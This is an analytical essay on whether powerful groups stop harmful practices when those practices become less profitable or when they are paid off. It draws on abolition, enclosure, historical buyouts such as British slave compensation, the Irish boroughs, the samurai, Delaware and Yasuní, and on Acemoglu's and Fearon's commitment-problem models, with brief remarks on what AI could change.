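Denmark's slave trade is a better example of a harm that ended when it had little value. In 1792, Denmark became the first European slave-trading state to ban the trade. The trade was insignificant to the Danish economy, Denmark's African forts were expensive, and the government expected Britain and France to ban the trade soon anyway. The minister mainly responsible for the ban was the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. But the ban took effect only after ten years, and it left slavery in place.

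### Who decided to end slavery?

The rule predicts the behaviour of slave owners fairly well. They used enslaved labour while it was profitable and stopped when the law forced them to, receiving £20 million in compensation. But in Britain Parliament made the decision, and many of its members owned no plantations. The public also pressed it to act. In 1833, almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and signatures in favour outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one.

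N was negative for these people, because they were willing to give up money to see slavery end. Between 1816 and 1865, Britain spent about £12 million trying to suppress other countries' slave trade, and British consumers probably paid more for sugar, coffee and cotton as a result. David Eltis, whose work the review discusses alongside Drescher's, concluded that antislavery policy conflicted with Britain's economic interests. He also found a possible link between antislavery and capitalism: as employers came to rely on wages and the desire for consumer goods to make people work, they had less use for the older belief that workers needed coercion. The petitions show the strength of public feeling, but the reviewer notes that Drescher does not explain how it changed votes in Parliament.

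The campaign at sea shows how little a moderate penalty achieves against a profitable harm. Between 1811 and 1860, traders brought about 2.25 million enslaved Africans to the Americas, most of them illegally. Eltis estimates that British pressure reduced this number by about 290,000, or roughly 11 percent. The reviewer thinks this understates the longer-term effect, because British pressure also encouraged antislavery movements elsewhere and eventually helped to clear slave ships from the seas.

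In the American South, too, slavery was profitable until the end. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that plantations using enslaved labour were about 35 percent more efficient than the family farms of the North. Critics have disputed that figure, partly because strong demand for cotton raised the value of what the plantations produced. But later research has supported the broader finding that slave labour could be productive and adapt to many kinds of work, including in factories and mines. The owners benefited from this efficiency because they took by force most of the value of enslaved people's work. Slavery in the United States ended through civil war, and there is little reason to think the owners would soon have abandoned it for lack of profit.

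### The English enclosures

Governments eventually stopped slavery and the use of CFCs, but during the English enclosures, Parliament helped the people causing the harm. Between about 1760 and 1830, it passed thousands of acts that turned open fields and common land into private holdings. The promoters needed the consent of the owners of most of the land by value. Poor villagers who grazed a cow or gathered fuel by custom often had no legal title, so they had little say and many received nothing.

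In an online debate about AI, one participant used England's enclosures to argue that a growing economy does not protect ordinary people. The elite had deliberately impoverished much of the country to enrich itself, he or she argued, and the economy had not suffered. Another replied that England went on to lead the Industrial Revolution over the following century, which brought lasting improvements in living standards for every class, and that enclosure probably helped by making farms more productive. The first answered that these benefits came later and to other people, and that most of the villagers who lost their land stayed poor for the rest of their lives.

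Economic historians disagree about how much enclosure added to output. Robert Allen concluded in 1982 that eighteenth-century enclosure mainly transferred existing income from farmers to landowners. More recently, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer compared parishes across England and found that enclosure raised crop yields considerably but also made landownership more unequal. Their result supports the second participant's view of farm productivity and the first participant's view of who gained.

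Workers also waited a long time to benefit. Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Enclosure was just one of many causes of this gap, but a labourer who lost access to the commons in 1780 would probably not have lived to see wages catch up.

For the landowners, M was large and the expected penalty was close to zero. If enclosure increased output, they could have compensated every villager in full and still profited. They generally didn't have to, because the villagers could not block an enclosure act or pay the landowners to withdraw it. The growth that followed suggests that enclosure may have been good for later generations, but it doesn't support the idea that the powerful share their gains when they can afford to.

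### Which harms end when the profit goes?

The rule is most encouraging for harms that are a by-product of making something people want. The CFCs in refrigerators damaged the ozone layer, but a chemical that cooled just as well could replace them without taking away anything that producers or customers valued. AI could make such substitutes much cheaper to find. The remaining obstacle is often that each firm loses by switching first, and a law or an enforceable agreement can remove it.

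The powerful are less likely to stop doing harm when the harm is itself the source of their gain. A landowner who takes the commons gains what others lose, and the land is still worth something when new wealth appears elsewhere. Forced labour could become unprofitable if machines did the same work for less, but the workers would then also lose any leverage they had from being needed.

Some harms are unprofitable from the start. A government may spend heavily on weapons or surveillance because it fears its rivals or wants to control its citizens, so there is no profit to take away. A government that wants security may have less reason to continue if the threat recedes. For a ruler who wants control, the remaining options are a very large payment or a penalty that outweighs the value of control.

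Technology can also increase M by making harm more profitable. Britain's factories lowered the cost of the manufactured goods that traders exchanged for captives on the African coast, even as its navy was trying to stop the trade. In the American South, Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that the amount of cotton an enslaved worker picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, mainly because planters adopted better varieties. The new varieties made slavery more profitable, which strengthened the incentive to defend it.

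The critic of the enclosures feared something similar from AI. Systems much more capable than today's firms could take people's property by means that are already legal, such as manipulative advertising, contracts with small print and lobbying for new rules. Suppose a scheme would take 10 from its victims but needs lawyers and salespeople who cost 12. Nobody who cares only about money will attempt it. If AI can do the same work for 1, the scheme earns 9, and only an expected penalty or a payment of at least 9 will stop it.

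## Have powerful groups been bought out before, and did it work?

Governments have bought powerful groups out of harmful practices and privileges several times, sometimes at enormous expense. In the rule M + N > P + B, M is what the practice earns, N is its other benefits to the owner, P is the expected penalty and B is the buyout. The government raises B until P + B is greater than M + N. Owners of seats in the Irish Parliament took compensation in 1800, Britain paid its slave owners in the 1830s, and Japan exchanged the hereditary incomes of its samurai for bonds in 1876. All three groups gave up what the government wanted. Abraham Lincoln's proposal to pay for the end of slavery in Delaware failed, and so did Ecuador's request that the rest of the world pay it to leave oil under a rainforest. Lincoln's offer was by far the cheapest of the five, so price alone does not explain which buyouts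 work.

### Britain's slave owners

The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 ended slavery in most British territories, though not in India, as Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* points out. Slave owners received £20 million in compensation, equal to 40 percent of government spending that year, according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024). That was roughly £25 for each of the about 800,000 people enslaved in the territories the Act covered, who received nothing themselves.

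The owners also got several more years of unpaid work. Children under six became free at once, but adults had to serve their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years. *British Treasury's tweet shows slavery still misunderstood*, published by the American racial justice group IBW21, describes the terms as 45 hours of unpaid field work a week. Apprenticeship ended early, on 1 August 1838, after four years. By then, a field worker on those hours would have done about 9,400 hours of unpaid work for a former owner.

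In May 1833, ministers proposed a loan of £15 million and a twelve-year apprenticeship. In the bargaining that followed, the owners and their allies in Parliament turned the loan into a larger grant, while abolitionists shortened the apprenticeship. The government borrowed most of the money, and taxpayers finished paying off the debt only in 2015.

The slave owners had good reason to settle. Petitions were reaching Parliament, and enslaved people in Jamaica had rebelled at Christmas 1831. Findmypast's *Legacies of British Slavery 1833* counts that rebellion as part of the campaign that led to abolition. An owner who held out risked another revolt, or a later Parliament that would pay less.

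The government could also check what it was buying, because colonies already kept registers of enslaved people to help enforce the 1807 ban on the slave trade. The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* describes the surviving registers, owners' claim forms and ledgers of each payment. A University College London project has used such records to document awards to 46,000 slave owners, according to its entry in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. Parliament also withheld each colony's money until the colony had passed adequate laws to implement abolition. Legal slavery never returned to the colonies covered by the Act.

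### The owners of Irish boroughs

Before 1801, Ireland had its own parliament in Dublin. Many of the 300 members of its House of Commons sat for boroughs with very few voters, where a local patron chose the member. Patrons treated these boroughs as property. One man bought control of Enniscorthy from his cousin for £3,000 in 1766, according to the Ulster Historical Foundation's *County Wexford*.

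After a rebellion in 1798, the British government wanted to merge the Irish Parliament with its own, which would abolish most of the boroughs. The Irish Commons rejected the plan in January 1799, when the government had offered the boroughs' patrons nothing. The government then promised compensation. The Irish Times' *A history of Ireland in 100 objects* reports that the Commons backed the union by 158 votes to 115 on 6 February 1800. Enniscorthy's new patron, Lord Lismore, received £15,000 for the borough, although £2,700 of that went to a man who had bought the seat in 1797 and then given it up.

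Sources disagree about the total compensation. Ulster Historical Foundation's *40 Geo. III, c. 34*, a summary of the compensation law, gives £15,000 per borough and £1,000,400 overall. An older popular history, Library Ireland's *The Union (1799-1800)*, gives £1,260,000. The second figure is probably nearer the truth, because it equals £15,000 for each of 84 boroughs and is close to the government's own estimate from February 1799. According to the same history, the sum was added to the Irish national debt. Irish taxpayers, most of whom had never had a say in who represented these boroughs, therefore paid the patrons' compensation.

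In *An Act of Power & Corruption* (History Ireland, 2000), the historian Patrick Geoghegan treats compensation as one of several things that changed between the two attempts at union. The government also handed out peerages, pensions and jobs, and it courted Catholics, whom it had previously kept at a distance. Geoghegan traces £63,650 of secret and partly illegal spending on the campaign, about 5 percent of the compensation. He thinks this spending only helped a campaign that depended mainly on other things, including some good arguments for union.

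Unlike a bribe, the compensation would go to patrons however they voted, as long as the union passed. Some of the union's fiercest opponents, such as the Marquess of Downshire, received it. It gave patrons one less reason to fear the union, while the peerages and pensions gave individual members a reason to support it.

In theory, ministers could reintroduce the plan every year, but they privately believed they had only one more chance. They were also prepared to promise Catholics the right to sit in Parliament if the union depended on their support. Many Catholics came to expect this right, but George III opposed it, and William Pitt's government fell largely over the issue. Unlike the patrons, who got cash, Catholics had only an expectation, and they had to wait until 1829 for the right.

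The boroughs never came back, and most of Ireland stayed in the union until 1922. Whether the buyout succeeded depends on one's view of the union. A buyout can remove a valuable institution as easily as a bad one, and many Irish people considered the union far more harmful than the corrupt boroughs.

### Japan's samurai

The samurai were a hereditary class of warriors who had become officials during Japan's long peace. With their families, they made up about 5 percent of the population, and they drew stipends from the lords of some 260 local states. In 1868, a group of lower-ranking samurai seized power in the name of the emperor. They soon found that the stipends took up between a quarter and a third of government spending, according to Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond*.

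The new rulers dealt with the lords first. In 1871, they abolished the local states but let the lords keep their private fortunes, gave them pensions and made them part of a new nobility. Every lord accepted. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021) explains that more than three-quarters of the states owed more than a year's revenue, so many lords were relieved to stop governing. The new government took over 23.4 million yen of these debts, according to the University of Tokyo's *Documents Relative to the Passing of the Old Regime, 1869-1870*. For a lord with an insolvent state, M was small or even negative, and the noble title replaced some of N.

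Ordinary samurai had more to lose. In 1873 and 1874, the government offered cash and bonds to any who would give up their stipends, and only about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876, it made the exchange compulsory and issued 173.9 million yen in bonds. Basco and Tang estimate that these bonds and the earlier voluntary payments together came to nearly half of Japan's national income. The government paid interest of 5 to 7 percent and redeemed the last of the bonds by 1906.

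The richest samurai received only a quarter of their former income. The poorest received nearly all of theirs, but the smallest stipends had never been worth much, and Yamada reports that the interest on the bonds was too little for most samurai households to live on. High inflation in the following years also made the bonds less valuable, and some samurai sold them at a discount. In 1905, almost 30 years after the exchange, the government was still issuing extra bonds to people who had received far too little or nothing.

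Four major revolts broke out within a year of the compulsory exchange. In the last and largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai fought the government and lost. The rulers had expected trouble and built up a central army before they changed either the lords' power or the stipends. B replaced only a quarter of a large stipend, so P had to outweigh the loss of the other three-quarters and of privileges such as carrying swords.

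Most samurai did not join the revolts. Yamada thinks this was largely because the government had found places for the samurai best able to lead a revolt. About 30 percent of former samurai got jobs in the new state, and they initially held nearly 80 percent of its posts. Others became teachers or started businesses with government loans. A survey of 342 government-backed projects found that 46 percent did well financially, 19 percent did badly, and the rest fell in between. Even some of the failures may have given their owners time to adjust.

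The bonds also gave their holders a reason to support the new government, since a successful rebellion might have made the bonds worthless. Former samurai and nobles used them to supply about three-quarters of the capital of Japan's new national banks, which grew from 6 to 153 in three years. Basco and Tang find that the bonds helped move regions with railways from farming into services but had little effect on long-run growth overall.

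The main losers were the poorer samurai, who had neither large bonds nor skills the state needed. Farmers gained legal title to the land they worked, but they paid the land tax that funded most of the government's spending, including the interest on the bonds.

### Lincoln's offer to Delaware

Delaware was a slave state that stayed in the Union when the American Civil War began in 1861. Fewer than 2 percent of its people were enslaved, and free Black residents outnumbered them by more than ten to one. Lincoln needed somewhere to test paying for emancipation. Muchnick (2019) notes in *The Proving Ground* that Lincoln's choices were limited to the four slave states that had not seceded and Washington, D.C.

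In November 1861, Lincoln invited Delaware's only congressman, George Fisher, to the White House. Fisher owned slaves but was willing to support a good enough offer. According to Abraham Lincoln's Classroom's *Abraham Lincoln and Delaware*, Lincoln suggested $300 for each enslaved person and Fisher asked for $500. In one of his drafts, Lincoln offered $719,200 in federal bonds, or $400 for each of the 1,798 people enslaved in Delaware in 1860, to be paid in 31 annual instalments of $23,200. Anyone over 35 would become free immediately, any child born after the law passed would be free, and slavery would end entirely in 1893.

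In March 1862, Lincoln calculated in his *Letter to James A. McDougal* that paying slaveholders $400 for each person enslaved in Delaware would cost less than half a day of the Civil War, which cost $2 million a day. At the same rate, freeing all 432,622 enslaved people in Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and Washington, D.C., would cost $173 million, or about 87 days of war. The plan would save money if it shortened the war by more than that.

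Delaware turned Lincoln down. Fisher found enough support in the state senate but not in the lower house, and his allies gave up early in 1862. Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Compensated Emancipation* reports that, according to the historian John Hope Franklin, opposition was too strong for the bills even to be introduced. Democrats saw the plan as a Republican scheme and as federal interference. They also objected that the state would be relying on a "mere pledge of Federal faith", an understandable worry when the instalments would run into the 1890s. Some taxpayers objected to helping pay owners who had kept people enslaved, when other owners had received nothing for freeing theirs.

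Race mattered at least as much as money. Only a few hundred people in Delaware owned slaves, so the plan offered nothing to most of the voters and legislators who could block it. Many of them valued white supremacy, which the plan threatened. *A House Divided* (Essah, 1996) reports that Fisher tried to win them over by promising that free Black people would leave the state. His opponents accused him of wanting to force Black and white people to marry. He lost his seat by 37 votes in November 1862.

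The owners had little reason to think that refusing would leave them worse off. Lincoln accepted that the federal government could not abolish slavery in a loyal state, and his Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 did not apply to Delaware. For an owner who valued his legal claim to one person at $600, turning down $400 would be a financial mistake only if he thought there was more than a one-in-three chance of losing that claim without payment. In December 1865, the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery throughout the country, and Delaware's owners received no compensation.

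### Ecuador's oil

In 2007, President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, one of the most biologically diverse places on Earth. In return, he asked other countries and private donors for $3.6 billion, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. Burning the oil would have released about 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the price was roughly $9 a tonne. That was low compared with most estimates of the damage a tonne causes, but the price per tonne avoided would have been higher if other producers had pumped more oil to replace Ecuador's.

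The United Nations agreed to manage the money through a trust fund, which opened in 2010. By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than half a percent of the target. Correa cancelled the offer, saying the world had failed Ecuador, and pumping began in 2016.

No country in particular was responsible for paying, and those that gave nothing would enjoy the same climate benefits as those that gave a lot. Germany had shown early interest, but its development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to pay into the fund because he objected to paying a country for not doing something and feared that others would make similar demands. The donors also couldn't force Ecuador to keep its promise not to drill. Ecuador offered them certificates that it would have to redeem if it drilled, but the oil would still be there for a future government that needed money badly enough to break the agreement.

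The parties to the offer did not include the people most directly affected, such as the Tagaeri and Taromenane, who live in the forest and avoid contact with outsiders. In a national referendum in August 2023, about 59 percent of voters chose to stop the drilling, without any payment from abroad. The government closed the first well a year later but said closing the rest would take several more years. Voters could succeed where the fund had failed because the law let them overrule the government, although they still depended on it to carry out their decision.

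### What made the difference?

In the successful cases, the government could pay, had some way to carry out the change, and asked for something that was hard to take back. Washington, D.C. shows how much the ability to carry out the change mattered. In April 1862, just after Delaware had refused Lincoln's offer, Congress freed about 3,000 people in the capital and compensated their owners. The owners received no more than $300 per person on average, less than Lincoln had offered in Delaware. But Congress governed the capital directly, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The District of Columbia Compensated Emancipation Act of 1862* shows that the law freed the people outright, so owners who refused the money would get nothing.

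| Buyout | Could the payer act without the group's consent? | How easily could the group reverse the change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British slave owners | Yes, by act of Parliament | Hard: owners lost their legal claim | Slavery ended, after four years of apprenticeship |
| Irish boroughs | No, it needed a majority in Dublin | Hard: the seats ceased to exist | The union passed at the second attempt |
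| Japanese samurai | Yes, with a new army | Hard: the state simply stopped the stipends | Held, after four revolts |
| Washington, D.C. | Yes, by act of Congress | Hard: people became free at once | Slavery ended |
| Delaware | No | Slavery would have lasted until 1893 | No deal |
| Yasuní oil | No | Easily: a later government could drill | Cancelled |

The Irish case is the exception, since the government needed the votes of people who stood to lose. It succeeded partly because the patrons who could block the union would also receive the compensation. In Delaware, voters who owned no slaves could block compensated emancipation, and paying the owners more would not have changed those voters' minds.

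Six cases are too few to say how much each condition matters, and the governments that could force a change may also have been the most determined to make it. Still, most of the successful buyouts were only partly voluntary. A third of eligible samurai accepted the voluntary offer, and the rest were forced to give up their stipends. Either side can refuse a true bargain, but these governments decided that the practice would end and used money to reduce the resistance.

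Lincoln's later proposals addressed the risk that a state would accept payment and then restore slavery. The draft bill he sent to Congress in July 1862 (*Message from President Lincoln*) would have paid a state in bonds only after it had lawfully abolished slavery, all at once if abolition was immediate and in instalments if it was gradual. That December, he proposed a constitutional amendment requiring any state that restored slavery to return its bonds. These terms protected the federal government against a broken promise, but they gave the states no stronger reason to agree.

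### The Danegeld problem

The most familiar objection to paying people to stop doing harm is that they will come back for more. The *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle* records that the English paid Viking raiders £10,000 in 991 and £48,000 in 1012, though some historians doubt the larger sums. These payments, later called Danegeld, did not bring lasting peace, and the Danish king Svein conquered England in 1013.

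Suppose raiders would do 50 worth of damage to a village each year but will stay away if paid 20 a year, while a permanent defence would cost 150. Paying looks sensible in any single year. After eight years, though, the village has paid 160, the raiders still have their ships, and the village still has no defence. Each payment buys only a year's pause, whereas a slave owner under the British Act gave up the legal claim itself and had nothing left to sell.

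Payments can also attract new wrongdoers. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take less care or behave worse because someone else will bear the consequences. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives buying a caged bird to free it as an example of trading for moral reasons. But if the seller uses the money to trap two more birds, the purchase increases the number of caged birds. Reducing that number would require the seller to leave the trade and a law to stop anyone else from taking the seller's place.

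The successful slavery buyouts largely avoided this because owners could not easily create more claims. Britain had banned the import of enslaved people long before it offered compensation, and had registers of those already there. Lincoln based his figures on the 1860 census, so bringing more people into Delaware would not have increased the payment. Anyone who starts the practice after it becomes illegal faces P and cannot expect B. The Yasuní offer had no such protection, so any country with oil under a forest could have asked for the same terms, as Niebel feared.

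Even after one practice is banned, people with other privileges can learn from the buyout that resisting can get them a better deal. British slave owners turned a £15 million loan into a £20 million gift by resisting, and anyone who expected similar treatment would have had a reason to hold out too. It is hard to know how often buyouts encourage resistance, because most privileged groups resist change anyway. A government can limit the problem by announcing that its offer will shrink over time, if people believe the announcement.

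### Compensation or extortion?

Some actors who ask for money to stop doing harm would do it even if nobody paid them, while others threaten harm only to get the money. Ecuador was the first kind, because it wanted the revenue from its oil and would have drilled if no fund had existed. Under the rule, an actor would do the harm anyway if M + N is greater than P, so a payment compensates it for a real sacrifice. If M + N is less than P, the actor would lose by doing the harm, and the threat makes sense only as a way to get paid.

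For instance, a factory that earns 10 from a dirty process and expects a fine of 2 would lose 8 by giving it up, so paying it 9 to stop is compensation. Suppose a second factory would lose 3 by switching to the dirty process, but threatens to switch unless its neighbours pay it 9. That payment would be extortion. If the neighbours could commit never to pay either factory, the first would keep polluting and the second would stay clean.

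The payer often can't see M or N, and the powerful actor may exaggerate them or, like Coase's cattle-raiser, push up the price before talks begin. A record of what the actor was doing before anyone mentioned payment is better evidence than anything it says afterwards.

Forethought distinguishes threats from trades somewhat differently. In its example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there, whereas an ordinary trade leaves both sides glad of it. Forethought worries that people with good values will be less willing to make threats, and could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. It also doubts that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be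 both stable and acceptable to everyone.

The two tests give different results for British slave owners. The owners were making money from slavery before anyone offered compensation, so under the first test they were giving up something they really had. Under the second, enslaved people would plainly have been better off if the owners had never been there, and the owners' income depended on daily threats of violence against them. A government can use the first test to judge whether refusing to pay would end the harm, but not whether the actor deserves to be paid.

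### Should wrongdoers be paid at all?

Many British abolitionists did not think that buying out slave owners had worked. Their campaign rested on the principle that no human being can own another, and compensation treated the owners as having lost legitimate property. IBW21's article argues that only the slave owners, who had campaigned for compensation for three decades, saw the payment as a good thing. People still felt strongly about it in 2018, when the British Treasury posted a cheerful message about how taxpayers had helped to end the slave trade, then deleted it. The debt from the payment lasted until 2015, so those taxpayers included descendants of the people those owners had enslaved.

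Victims can also end up contributing to a buyout in other ways. Apprentices contributed their labour, and Irish taxpayers took on the debt from buying out boroughs that had denied most of them representation. A buyout can leave everyone better off than before and still require victims to contribute, because the comparison is with a situation in which they were already being harmed.

The strongest argument for compensating British slave owners is that holding out for abolition without payment could have kept people enslaved for longer. If the £20 million in compensation brought abolition forward by five years, it spared about 800,000 people five years of slavery each, or 4 million years in total, at a cost of £5 for each year. If Parliament would have abolished slavery in 1833 anyway, the money did nothing for the people enslaved. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the payment,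 but the owners had powerful allies in both Houses, and abolitionists who disliked the payment had to weigh it against the risk of losing the bill.

A buyout may also prevent a war. At Lincoln's $400 a person, freeing all of the nearly 4 million people enslaved in the United States would have cost about $1.6 billion, which would have paid for 790 days of war at the daily cost he used. The war lasted almost 1,460 days and killed more than 600,000 soldiers. But this comparison doesn't show that a buyout could have prevented the war, because the states that seceded never showed any sign that their slaveholders would sell. Muchnick mentions modern historians, economists and journalists who consider compensated emancipation to have been economically and socially impossible at the time.

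Neither reply justifies paying only the owners. A government that has to buy off people who can block a reform could also compensate the victims, and it doesn't need to pay opponents it can safely overrule. In Washington, Congress set aside money for freed people only if they agreed to emigrate. In Britain, owners sat in a Parliament that the people they had enslaved could not vote for.

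## Why do deals with the powerful fail even when everyone could gain?

One objection to Lincoln's offer in Delaware was that the state would have to trust a federal promise to keep paying for decades. The hopeful argument's fourth assumption is that both sides will keep such promises, even after the balance of power between them shifts. A commitment problem arises when one party will later gain by breaking its promise and nothing can stop it. The other side foresees this and refuses a deal that would have left both better off.

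### The political Coase theorem

Under the political Coase theorem, power determines who gets the gains from good policies, but not whether societies adopt them. Its best-known defenders are the economists Gary Becker and Donald Wittman. Becker argued in the 1980s that competition between pressure groups pushes governments towards efficient policies, because a government has reason to achieve any goal as cheaply as possible. If one way of giving farmers 10 costs taxpayers 12 and another costs 20, taxpayers prefer the first and farmers have no reason to object. Wittman went further, claiming that democracies with rational voters are about as efficient as markets. Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, adds that on Becker's view politicians can profit by bringing more people into the bargaining, because that creates larger gains to divide.

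A poor country with bad policies does not easily refute this defence. Its government may have chosen the best policies available in difficult circumstances, or its leaders may have made an honest mistake. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu tries to rule out both explanations by comparing North and South Korea. They shared a language and culture, and each had an income of about $770 per person in 1950. The North had more heavy industry. By the late 1990s, income per person was $12,152 in the South and $1,183 in the North. Acemoglu accepts that the North's leaders may at first have believed in central planning. But by the 1990s at the latest they could see that it had failed, and they kept it because it served their own interests.

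His other example is the English Puritans, who made opposite choices in two colonies. They founded the Massachusetts Bay colony in 1630, and historians often praise its institutions. Around the same time, other Puritans founded a colony on Providence Island in the Caribbean, where they adopted slavery immediately and made most of their money by raiding Spanish ships. The two groups presumably held much the same beliefs but had different opportunities for profit.

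These cases show that the theorem can fail badly, but not how often. Acemoglu agrees that some forces push societies towards efficiency, and he notes that the United States and continental Europe have done about equally well with quite different policies. The question is why a ruler who cares only about himself would keep a country poor when he could let it grow and take a large share, or as Acemoglu puts it, "predate" efficiently.

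### Two promises that nobody can enforce

A private contract works because the state can force both parties to honour it. When one party is the state itself, or a group that controls the state, no higher authority can enforce the deal. Acemoglu divides the resulting commitment problem into two parts.

First, a ruler who keeps power cannot bind himself to his promises. He can promise a low tax so that people will plant more, but once the harvest is in, he can take all of it. If people expect this, they plant little, and the ruler ends up with less than the low tax would have raised.

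Second, a ruler who gives up power cannot be sure that anyone will pay him afterwards. Suppose the citizens offer him 20 a year for life if he steps down. Once he does, they hold the power and he cannot make them pay. Irish Catholics were in a similar position once the union had passed.

Paying everything in advance would solve the second problem, but it is rarely possible. If someone values a payment next year at 90 percent of the same payment today, 20 a year forever is worth 200 to them. If the country's entire annual harvest is 100, the citizens cannot raise that much at once. Britain could pay off its slave owners quickly because it could borrow from lenders who trusted it to repay them.

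### How much must a ruler receive to keep his word?

Even without enforcement, a ruler may keep a promise because he wants people to go on producing. A simplified version of Acemoglu's model shows when this motive is enough to make him keep it. Each year, the citizens produce output Y and the ruler takes an agreed tax T. If he seizes everything, he gets Y once and nothing afterward, because the citizens stop producing anything he can take.

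How he compares the two depends on his discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit received next year. Keeping the deal is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

and seizing the output is worth Y. The ruler therefore keeps his word if

T ≥ (1 − δ)Y

With an output of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, he needs a tax of at least 10. If the discount factor is 0.5, he cares much less about the future and needs at least 50.

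The minimum is a fixed share of output, so greater abundance does not reduce it. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 needs 10 percent whether the economy produces 100 or 100,000. Steady growth does lower it, because future payments are then larger than present ones. If output and the tax both grow by 5 percent a year, the ruler will accept 5.5 percent. But this works only if seizing the output would end the growth.

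A tax of 50 may be more than the citizens are willing to pay. In Acemoglu's full model, they decide how hard to work before the ruler sets the tax, and they can work less productively in an informal sector that he cannot tax. Suppose a harvest of 100 takes effort they value at 50, while informal work would give them a net benefit of 25. The harvest is then worth 50 to them before tax, so they will choose informal work if they expect a tax above 25.

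With a discount factor of 0.9, any tax between 10 and 25 suits both sides. With a discount factor of 0.5, no tax does, because the ruler needs at least 50 and the citizens will not pay more than 25. The citizens go back to informal work, the ruler gets nothing, and the two sides together have 25 instead of 50. Both know that a tax of 20 would be better for everyone, but also that the ruler would not stick to it.

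### What the full model adds

A ruler who may soon lose power has less reason to protect his future income. Suppose his discount factor is 0.9 and a rival has a 20 percent chance of replacing him each year. Next year's tax is worth only 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, of this year's. He needs a tax of at least 28 to keep his word, which is again more than the citizens will pay. In Acemoglu's model, the risk of replacement would not affect output if people could enforce agreements against the ruler, but without enforcement it can prevent a deal.

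The two sides may still secure part of the gain by producing less. If the citizens reduce the harvest to 72, their effort costs them about 26, and they are willing to pay up to 21 in tax. The ruler now needs only 28 percent of 72, or about 20, because there is less to seize. The largest harvest for which this works is about 86.

Each citizen would still like to produce more, so something has to hold production down. In this example, a 28 percent tax on output discourages just enough work to keep the harvest at 72, and it raises the 20 that the ruler needs. By limiting the harvest, the tax keeps the ruler's temptation small enough for him to resist. Acemoglu says he does not know how important this reason for inefficient taxes is in practice.

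How much the country produces now depends on who has more bargaining power, contrary to the political Coase theorem. The ruler would choose the harvest of 86, since he shares in the output and does none of the work, while the citizens would choose 72. Giving the citizens more say lowers output in this model, though it leaves them better off.

Outside checks on the ruler make his promises easier to keep. Suppose that if the ruler seizes the harvest, the citizens have a 50 percent chance of removing him before he can enjoy it. The ruler with a discount factor of 0.5 then needs only 25 instead of 50, and 25 is the most the citizens will pay. Constitutional limits can help in a similar way, by making the ruler less likely to gain from breaking a promise.

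The model also includes income from natural resources, such as oil, which the ruler can take whether or not anyone works. He would get all of this income without a deal, so any deal must also give him all of it. The citizens' only threat is to stop working, which does not reduce oil revenue. If AI did all the work in an economy, a ruler could take practically all its income whether or not citizens worked, and they would lose the threat that makes Acemoglu's ruler keep his word.

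### Why an elite may refuse to become richer

The powerful sometimes block a change that would raise their income. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that elites do this when a new technology or institution threatens their future political power. They call such elites "political losers", as opposed to economic losers, whose income the change would reduce directly.

Suppose an elite receives 30 a year and expects to stay in power. With a discount factor of 0.9, its position is worth 300. A new technology would raise its income to 40 a year, but would also create a 10 percent chance each year that it loses power and the income that comes with it. Its position would be worth 40 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 211. The elite would therefore have good reason to block the technology, even though its income would be a third higher in the first year.

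Suppose everyone else would gain 10 a year and could give up no more than that. If they gave the elite all 10 every year it ruled, its position would be worth about 263, which is still less than 300. They would have to pay the rest after the elite lost power, when it could no longer force them to.

A more productive technology can overcome this. If the technology doubled the elite's income to 60, the elite's position would be worth about 316, and it would accept the risk. But if the annual chance of losing power were 30 percent, its income would have to rise to 111, nearly four times the original figure. An elite that expected to lose power after one year would need ten times its normal income in that year. Larger gains can therefore persuade an elite whose power is fairly safe, but they are much less effective with one that expects the new technology to remove it from power.

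The same fear can affect organisations. Acemoglu cites work by Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales in which groups within an organisation make inefficient choices because each fears that another will grow richer and later demand more concessions.

### The deals that could prevent wars

War is the most destructive kind of failed bargain, and political scientists have studied it as one. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting, so they would have been better off agreeing before the war to whatever settlement they eventually reach.

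Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. In a war, the stronger would have a 70 percent chance of winning all of it, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger side and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the weaker. Any split that gives the stronger side between 0.6 and 0.8 is better than war for both, so the bargaining range is 0.2 wide, which equals their combined losses from fighting.

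Fearon suggests several reasons why states may miss this range. One is private information. If the weaker side thinks the stronger has only a 50 percent chance of winning, it may offer just 0.4, and the stronger side will refuse. The stronger side could say how strong it is, but a weak state would make the same claim if that brought a better offer. Another reason is that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon considers this very important in practice, but he sets it aside to ask why even states that count all the costs sometimes fight.

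Private information is a poor explanation for long wars. A quarter of civil wars last at least ten years, according to figures in Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, and by then each side has usually learned a lot about the other's strength. Powell makes a similar point about the start of the Second World War in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years, and became readier to fight as it grew more certain of them. Powell argues that in such cases there is still a division both sides would prefer to war, but they cannot commit to it.

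### What happens when power shifts quickly?

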